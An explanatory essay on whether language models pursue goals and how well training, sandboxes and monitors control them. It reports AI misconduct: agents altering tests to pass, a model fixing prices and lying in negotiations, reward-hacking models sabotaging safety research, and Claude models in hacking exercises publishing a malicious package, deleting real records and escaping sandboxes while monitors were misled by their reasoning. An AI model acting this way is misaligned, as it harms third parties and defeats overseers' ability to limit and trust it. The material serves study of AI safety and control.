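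A test with an imaginary coin is harder to explain if only the Assistant character has goals. The researchers wrote a user's message that offers two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the next word is still part of the user's message, not the Assistant's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favored the result that led to the harmless task across 50 versions, including ones that swapped heads and tails, while the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

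Post-training had therefore shifted the model's predictions about the world toward what the Assistant would prefer. On the shoggoth view, this could be because the network has preferences of its own. On the operating system view, it could be because the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. The model may also have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

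### What heavy reinforcement learning might add

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has no persona. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. In chess, such a network consistently plays toward checkmate.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why a language model might turn out differently. First, post-training may mostly draw out what the base model already has, though the experiments on reinforcement learning only partly support this. Second, the base model's characters already provide machinery for pursuing aims, and adapting it is easier than building new machinery, much as evolution adapted the same bones into arms, wings and flippers. Both reasons weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, especially on tasks unlike anything a person does.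 The researchers' impression is that the persona account didn't get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they didn't measure this.

The post *RL creates split personas* argues that heavy reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in each setting. Suppose a model can pass some programming exercises by cheating. Each reward for cheating teaches it both that cheating is fine in general and that cheating is fine in exercises like this one. Other training cancels the general lesson but leaves much of the narrow one intact, so the model is scrupulous in conversation but cheats in long programming tasks. The post adds that beliefs can split in the same way. If training rewards a model for breaking into systems and never penalizes it for doing so, it always rewards the conclusion "this is only a simulation",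 however real the surroundings look.

The post offers no new experiments, and another explanation fits some of the same behaviour. A single persona may have learned to work out what the grader wants in each case and supply it. The post replies that researchers can train a model to answer with one token whenever a prompt contains the word "banana", and that it is hard to believe the model imagines a grader who wants this.

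Both explanations still attribute the aims to personas, although rewards determined which persona appears. The stronger objection is that enough reinforcement learning could give a language model aims that belong to no character, like those of the chess network. Nobody has shown this in a leading model, but it is hard to rule out because Marks and colleagues have no good way to tell whether the features that appear in post-training extend the Assistant or are something new.

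### Why watching behaviour isn't enough

The obvious way to find out a system's goals is to watch what it does. One formal measure, by MacDermott and colleagues, is how well you could predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal as effectively as possible. A mouse that takes the best route to the cheese at every turn of a maze scores high, while one that wanders at random scores zero.

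In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so the measure gives any mouse a score of zero, even one desperately searching for cheese. If a second mouse is after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

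The most difficult problem for such measures is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want to eat that piece of cheese, to eat any food, or to keep the cheese from other mice, and all of these goals predict the same run. Viktor's lost queen also fits several explanations: he may want to lose, he may want a bigger bet on the next game, or he may be bad at chess.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve this, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to identify each one's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a model of behaviour fits a system, and recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations.

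Experimenters can narrow down the possible descriptions by moving the cheese or replacing it with soap of the same colour. They can't reduce the list to one, and the descriptions that remain may predict different behaviour in situations nobody has tried. The experiment with small networks is weaker evidence because it used raw weights. People who study language models usually examine the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input, which provide much more information about what it is doing.

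### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a maze drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls.

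The model chose the best available move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as heading right. When a locked door blocked the way, it also handled the intermediate aim of fetching the key, then opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

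Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those mazes, compared with 76% of identical mazes without a key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress, as in games, and that this association competes with the task in the prompt.

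To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time and placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were good ones on this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the decoded map, so the model may often have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of where it was.

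That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because one or two of the four possible moves in an open maze lead toward the goal, so even a random map would account for a quarter to a half of the mistakes. The real maze also predicted 87% of the model's moves, slightly more than the decoded map did. The probe may be too imprecise to do better, since it has to pick a single square for the goal.

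The researchers also looked for plans, using a second probe. After the model had finished reasoning, they could read its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Before the reasoning, they could read its next five moves in order 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. The model therefore contains some information about a plan. It is less clear whether the model uses that information, because altering its internal numbers changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. The model's behaviour is still good evidence that a small language model can pursue a goal given in its prompt, although the useless keys show that the prompt isn't the only influence on what it does.

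### Consistent preferences

A model with a lasting goal should have preferences that stay the same from one question to the next. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly had the models choose between two of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders.

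They then tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average utility μₓ, which measures how desirable it is, and a variance σₓ² to allow for inconsistent answers. In this scheme

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

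Larger models fitted the scheme better. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. The largest models produced cycles in under 1% of all sets of three, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Some models had alarming preferences, such as valuing their own existence above human well-being. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

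Later researchers have questioned whether a single utility scale is the right way to summarize a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a cycle in GPT-OSS-20B's answers to dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. The model picks a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly picks the old woman over the athlete. Such inconsistencies persisted after the researchers controlled for random variation, so the model may be switching between several rankings.

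*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with amounts of money. If a model judges that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that the person would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise them. But the judgments were about a person's preferences, so they are less direct evidence of what the model itself prefers.

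A more serious doubt is whether the preferences affect anything besides the answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed the earlier result in seven newer models, where a single ranking predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. They then told each model that if its essay won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. Other models judged the two essays without knowing which outcome each was written for. The researchers repeated the test with grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations.

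| What the researchers varied | How often the judges chose the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or disliked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The prospect of a preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four kinds of writing. A plea for effort reliably improved it in 25, so the models could evidently produce better work and the judges could detect it.

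This is good evidence against treating the rankings as motives. It doesn't show that the models are indifferent to outcomes, because their work got worse when success would have funded something harmful. Developers also train assistants to behave like a conscientious translator, who takes the same care over a client she likes and one she doesn't. The way researchers measure preferences matters too. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from a model's choices between uncertain outcomes describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states.

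Language models that are free to set their own goals show little sign of already having any. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players choose which of six potions to brew and have to discover the recipes. The 175 human players explored gradually, each in their own way. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept brewing one potion once they had found its recipe or did surprisingly badly. Different runs of the same model were much alike.

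### Wrong goals or no goal

If a capable model did have a lasting aim that its developers never intended, its failures should lean consistently in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether real failures look like that or like a mess that serves no aim. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

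Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance the incoherence. Suppose a hotel needs 100 chairs for a wedding and asks two models to place the order, twice each (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
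|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 110 and 130 | 120 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Larger | 98 and 112 | 105 | 25 | 49 | 74 | 66% |

The smaller model consistently orders too many chairs, as if it were aiming at 120. The larger one has less bias and less variance, but its incoherence is more than three times as high because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. Rising incoherence therefore doesn't mean a model has become more erratic overall.

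Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of this. But the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question, which succeeded about equally often.

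As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though this second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function step by step. As these transformers grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to move toward sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

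Averaging several attempts reduces incoherence, since the average of four independent answers has a quarter of the variance of a single answer. For the larger model in the example, that would cut the incoherence from 66% to 33%. However, averaging can't help once an agent has already sent the order.

The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for tasks with a known right answer, where training rewarded that answer. They point out that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias won't shrink as models improve and could come to dominate. Exam questions also give a model with an unwanted aim no occasion to act on it, so its errors on them may be only random.

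### Base models, assistants and agents

The claim that language models have "no explicit goals" is close to true for base models. Nobody writes an objective into them, pre-training doesn't reward them for steering events, and in the coin test the base model usually favoured neither result. But base models can simulate characters who have goals, so a lack of explicit goals doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour.

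Assistants have no explicit goals in LeCun's sense either. Anthropic can't edit a line in Claude that contains its objective. But post-training gave the Assistant stable preferences, and these affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's prediction of a coin flip. Researchers haven't settled whether those preferences belong only to a character or also to the network, and the essay competitions suggest that many of the rankings they have measured aren't motives.

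The phrase becomes misleading when applied to agents. In one simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. These actions were goal-directed because it chose them for their effect on profit. A sentence in the prompt was enough to make it act this way, without a built-in objective.

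A language model can therefore pursue a goal even though it has no explicit one. But without an explicit goal, operators can't look up what an agent is pursuing, and they can't be sure that the task they typed will outweigh other goals it learned in training, such as reaching the key in a maze without a door. This supports LeCun's worry that such systems are hard to control, but it counts against his view that agents which break into other companies' computers are only doing as they were asked.

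## What it means to control a language model, and how well training does it

Operators can't directly check what an agent is pursuing, so they have to judge from its behaviour whether they control it. A controllable system has to follow instructions, stay within limits, accept correction and behave predictably in new situations, since nobody can test every situation in advance. A model can have some of these properties and lack others.

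### Four properties of control

Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to rebook patients when a dentist is ill.

| Property | At the dental practice | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | The agent moves Monday's patients to other days | Grades on a large sample of ordinary requests, including vague ones |
| Staying within limits | It never opens medical notes, even to find out who is most urgent | Tests in which breaking the limit would help, and attempts by skilled people to make it fail |
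| Accepting correction or shutdown | It stops halfway when the receptionist tells it to | Interruptions at many points, especially when stopping leaves the task unfinished |
| Behaving predictably in new situations | The booking system crashes, and the agent does what the staff would have expected | Predictions that researchers write down before testing the model on something unlike its training |

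These properties can conflict. If a patient asks the agent to read out her neighbour's notes, it can't both follow the instruction and respect the limit, so somebody has to decide in advance which takes priority.

A low failure rate is also different from a guarantee. If a model passes all 3,000 of its tests, its operator can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. At 20 million runs a day, that could still mean up to 20,000 failures a day, and the estimate applies only to situations like those in the tests. A guarantee covers every input, including inputs nobody has thought of, and no developer can offer one about what a large language model will write. The practice can get close to a guarantee for the medical notes by never giving the agent access to them, although this relies on the records system having no security holes.

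### How developers steer a model

Preference training starts with people comparing pairs of responses and choosing the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores, the probability is 50%. If A scores three points higher, it is 95%. The reward model can then score millions of responses that no person has read, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

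average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is the log of the ratio of the new model's probability for a response to the original model's, averaged over responses the new model writes. The number β sets the weight of the drift penalty. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people compared. Without it, the language model could start producing flattery or nonsense that scores well.

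This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each response

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β)

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose someone asks how many painkillers they can safely take, and the original model answers carefully 60% of the time and carelessly 40% of the time. The reward model scores the careful answer three points higher.

| β | Careless answers after training |
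|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 0.25 | 0.0004% |

Lowering β makes the careless answer much rarer but never impossible, because the formula multiplies its probability by a number above zero. It also gives the model more freedom to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a better response, and large developers now publish standards for this. OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

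OpenAI's new Model Spec covers all four properties of control. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the revision also adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

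But writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. Developers have to turn the document into examples and scores, and what the model learns from these may differ slightly from what the document says. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new Spec and that it is exploring other training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

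### LeCun's case against fine-tuning

LeCun wants safety "by design" because he thinks fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples) can't provide it. He argues that there are too many possible prompts to train on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber those any developer could train on. On the rest, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalised from its training, which nobody has checked.

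The second part of the argument is that fine-tuning makes unwanted outputs less likely without removing them. The base model learned from text that includes fraud, abuse and bad medical advice, and it gives every token at least a tiny probability. Preference training rescales those probabilities. Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it, some prompt will bring it back.

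Training a model on a small fraction of the possible prompts doesn't by itself make it unsafe. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model that has seen a minute fraction of them can learn to add the others. Safety depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new prompts as addition does, and researchers can test that.

A probability above zero can also be too small to matter. If a harmful answer had a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a system answering a million prompts per second for a century would almost certainly never give it. But nobody can confirm such a low probability by testing, since 3,000 tests without a harmful answer show only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

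Wolf and colleagues' theorem shows that a bad prompt exists, but the prompt may have to be very long, and ordinary users may never type it. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, while a company can limit the length of prompts and have a second system check the answers. The theorem matters most when somebody is looking for the bad prompt, because a low average failure rate on ordinary prompts is then little reassurance. LeCun's argument therefore rules out a guarantee from fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how low the failure rate can go.

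### Bad habits that spread

Some experiments on generalisation support LeCun's worry. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers whose code contained security holes that the answers didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time. On a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, it did so about 6% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

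Comparison models stayed normal when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The requested code was just as insecure, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. The persona account can explain the difference, since only unrequested security holes suggest a malicious character.

This suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add a line to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues describe how a model trained this way on insecure code no longer becomes broadly misaligned, because writing insecure code on request is only following instructions.

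The remedy also works when a model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, this wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on nearly every task.

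Inoculation therefore limits the spread of a bad habit more than the habit itself. It also requires developers to know which bad behaviour their training rewards. For example, they can add a line about cheating on tests only if they have noticed that the tests allow it.

### Good habits that spread

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote out fifteen desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then generated difficult conversations about these traits in twelve fields, such as law and education, with criteria for grading each response.

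In one conversation, a warehouse director expects visitors in 50 minutes and wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter, which would mean updating their software while most of them are working. A good response is to look for a way to avoid the update and, if there isn't one, to update only a few robots that are charging and set conditions for stopping.

The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing power. One had ordinary reinforcement learning throughout, and the other had 5% of its data replaced with these conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had designed independently, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

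A narrower version that used only conversations about health still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The rewards seem to explain these gains better than the choice of conversations does. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the representative tests improved significantly.

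Training for good traits may also protect a model against later bad training. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, a model trained this way scored 0.08 lower on one test of general misalignment, while a comparison model scored 0.36 lower. But the comparison model had none of this reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected it just as well.

The study is direct evidence against the coverage argument, because 5% of the training data improved behaviour in many situations that it didn't cover. But the improvement is far from a guarantee of good behaviour. A score of 0.40 still means a lot of cheating, and Jagadeesh and colleagues report that accepting correction is still a relative weakness of recent models.

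A model's good behaviour can also weaken during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They used a direction in each network's internal numbers that tracks how much the model is acting as an assistant. The models stayed in that role when users asked for help with programming or other practical tasks. They tended to drift out of it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

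Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant's character. They then kept the internal measure within its normal range while the model ran, which reduced harmful responses without making the model less capable. An operator can therefore impose some limits directly on a network after training. But this kind of limit restrains one broad tendency and can't be used to set a rule such as "never open medical notes".

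### How often agents cheat

Agents have more opportunities to break rules than chatbots do, because they take actions. An agent cheats when it makes a task look finished without doing it properly, for example by altering the test its program has to pass. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found large differences in how often agents cheated.

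| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate of cheating is nearly 80 times the lowest. All five models generate text one token at a time, so generating text this way doesn't by itself make a model cheat often. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap, but the models also differ in size and age.

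Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per task, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if the risk in each task were independent. Real work may offer more or fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so an operator can't assume the same rates will apply.

### Claude models in real computer systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure hacking ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

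In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, as part of its plan to reach the practice target. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that were checking it for threats. One of these systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

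Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company that had almost the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit, but the software around it had a broken quit command. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's machine.

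Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) had blamed mainly operational failures, because the models often described the internet as a simulation. The September assessment was harsher. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward carrying on, and that it was reckless.

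The researchers then reran parts of the incident with changes. At the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to the malicious package, they gave it clearer signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package there.

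A reminder about limits worked, but its effect weakened within a few steps. The researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 55% with one step in between and 40% with three. The pattern resembles the earlier experiments with running totals, in which a record of past mistakes led to more mistakes. At the dental practice, a rule about medical notes might similarly have less effect as the agent gets further into its task.

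To compare models, Anthropic simulated such situations. One simulation was an exercise that a model could complete only by going outside its limits. Another used ordinary programming tasks that a model couldn't finish without leaving its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
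| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These percentages probably overstate the danger in everyday use. The program running the first test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and models that concluded their surroundings were fake were right. But the two columns also rank the models' safety differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. A good result on one test of whether a model respects limits is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another.

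Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly, so the model also failed on predictability. The company couldn't find a single cause. One theory is that training on simulated break-ins teaches models to conclude that everything is a simulation. Anthropic found reasoning of this kind in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but biased reasoning in general didn't become more common as training went on. Encouragingly, biased reasoning was less common in the newest models, although Anthropic had not been closely tracking it when it trained them.

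### Did the agents do what they were asked?

LeCun has a much simpler explanation of such incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. He says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and he told Forlini in October 2026 that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

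He is right about much of this. Anthropic also thinks its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. None of the original prompts listed which systems were off limits. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals or tried to hide what they had done.

"Exactly" is too strong, however. A locksmith hired to test one office who breaks into the one next door hasn't done exactly what the client asked, even if the client didn't rule it out. When Anthropic did tell Mythos 5 to touch only the systems in its task, the model still carried on 60% of the time if it had taken three steps since the reminder. When researchers first asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to enter the real company's system, it said yes in 75% of its answers. When they asked who had given permission,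 it always conceded that nobody had.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute is a better check on LeCun's explanation because it involved no leak. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access as standard. LeCun could fairly call the open connection a bad decision, but closing it would have been unnecessary if the model could stay within limits.

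LeCun's explanation that the agents did exactly what people asked seems to conflict with his claim that language models "are not controllable", because it would mean the agents were at least following instructions. The two are consistent if he means that the models pursue the task they are given but contain nothing that enforces a limit on how they do it. The incidents support that reading fairly well, since Mythos 5 worked hard at its exercise while the reminder about limits faded.

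On that reading, though, it isn't reassuring that the agents did as asked, because an agent that pursues its task without dependable limits becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and only its surroundings restrict what it can do. LeCun's position of having "zero concerns" about the incidents is therefore justified only if people build sandboxes that agents can't escape.

### What secure surroundings can replace

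A secure sandbox can provide most of the control needed during hacking tests. Developers can't rely on the model to refrain from attacks, because the test requires them, but the practice network can run without internet access. Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun that the failures were elementary. In a PBS interview, he called OpenAI's precautions "amateur hour" and asked for industry standards that would require companies to monitor their agents and check that sandboxes work.

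A sandbox also has to contain a model that can find ways out. Anthropic's partner left a connection open, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to be isolated. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens praised both companies for telling the public that models can get past sandboxes by themselves. As models get better at finding security holes, sandboxes that worked a year earlier may no longer be enough.

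Developers can add monitors that check what an agent does and block dangerous actions. If a model attempts something harmful in 1% of runs and a monitor misses a tenth of the attempts, harm gets through in 0.1% of runs. But this calculation assumes the two failures are independent. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning about a simulation misled the monitor too. When the monitor was not shown that reasoning, it flagged about half.

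Other monitors did better, including new ones Anthropic built to detect attempts to leave a sandbox. A system that normally checks Claude's programming work would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that attack looked like an ordinary exercise. The safeguards in Anthropic's public products would have ended all three sessions almost at once, but the testers had switched them off because they would have prevented the exercises.

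Restricting an agent's surroundings gives less control outside a test, because an agent is useful only if it can act on something real. A dental practice that uses an agent to move appointments can withhold medical notes from it, limit it to ten changes an hour and keep a copy of the appointment book. The agent could still move a patient with a spreading infection to next month, using only the access that the practice meant it to have.

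## Proposed designs that would be controllable by construction

Some researchers want to make a system controllable through its design, relying less on what training happened to teach it or on the quality of a sandbox. LeCun would give the system explicit goals and limits. Evan Hubinger and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed getting useful work from a predictor that has no goals. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models are already safer than the alternatives because people write the agents' goals in plain language.

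### Planning with a task cost and guardrails

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI. In LeCun's Harvard slides, a perception module first turns camera images and other inputs into a representation of the current state. The system then imagines a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the state that would follow each one. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalise dangerous states anywhere along the way. The system searches for the cheapest sequence and carries it out:

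best plan = the actions a₀, …, a_(T−1) that minimise C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T)

Here s_t is the predicted state after t actions, C is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost. LeCun notes that this is the same as model predictive control, which engineers have used for decades to run chemical plants. He adds a world model that learns from video and other sensor data.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of hot soup to the table while a toddler plays on the floor. The task cost is the number of seconds until the soup arrives, up to a maximum of 60. The guardrail cost is 1,000 times the predicted chance of bumping into the child. (The numbers are invented.)

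| Plan | Task cost | Chance of a bump | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight across | 10 | 2% | 20 | 30 |
| Go round the sofa | 18 | 0.1% | 1 | 19 |
| Stay at the hob | 60 | 0% | 0 | 60 |

The robot goes round the sofa. If its designers had multiplied the chance of a bump by 100 instead of 1,000, the totals would be 12, 18.1 and 60, and the robot would walk straight past the child. The robot's choice changes at a multiplier of about 421, and the designers can't work out from the architecture whether to set the multiplier above or below that number.

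LeCun often describes guardrails as constraints that the system must obey, which would avoid this trade-off. But if the robot had to refuse any plan with more than, say, a 0.05% chance of a bump, it would never leave the hob, because both routes exceed that limit. The limit also applies only to the chance that the world model predicts, so it protects the child only if the model is right about where she will be.

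The system described in the slides can handle uncertainty by planning for either the average outcome or the worst plausible one. It also plans at several levels. For a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the top level predicts that reaching the airport would help. That becomes the goal for the level below, which works out how to find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

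For the world model, LeCun proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the current video frame x and the next frame y into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes the numbers for x and the robot's action a, and tries to produce the numbers for y:

loss = distance between predictor(encoder(x), a) and encoder(y)

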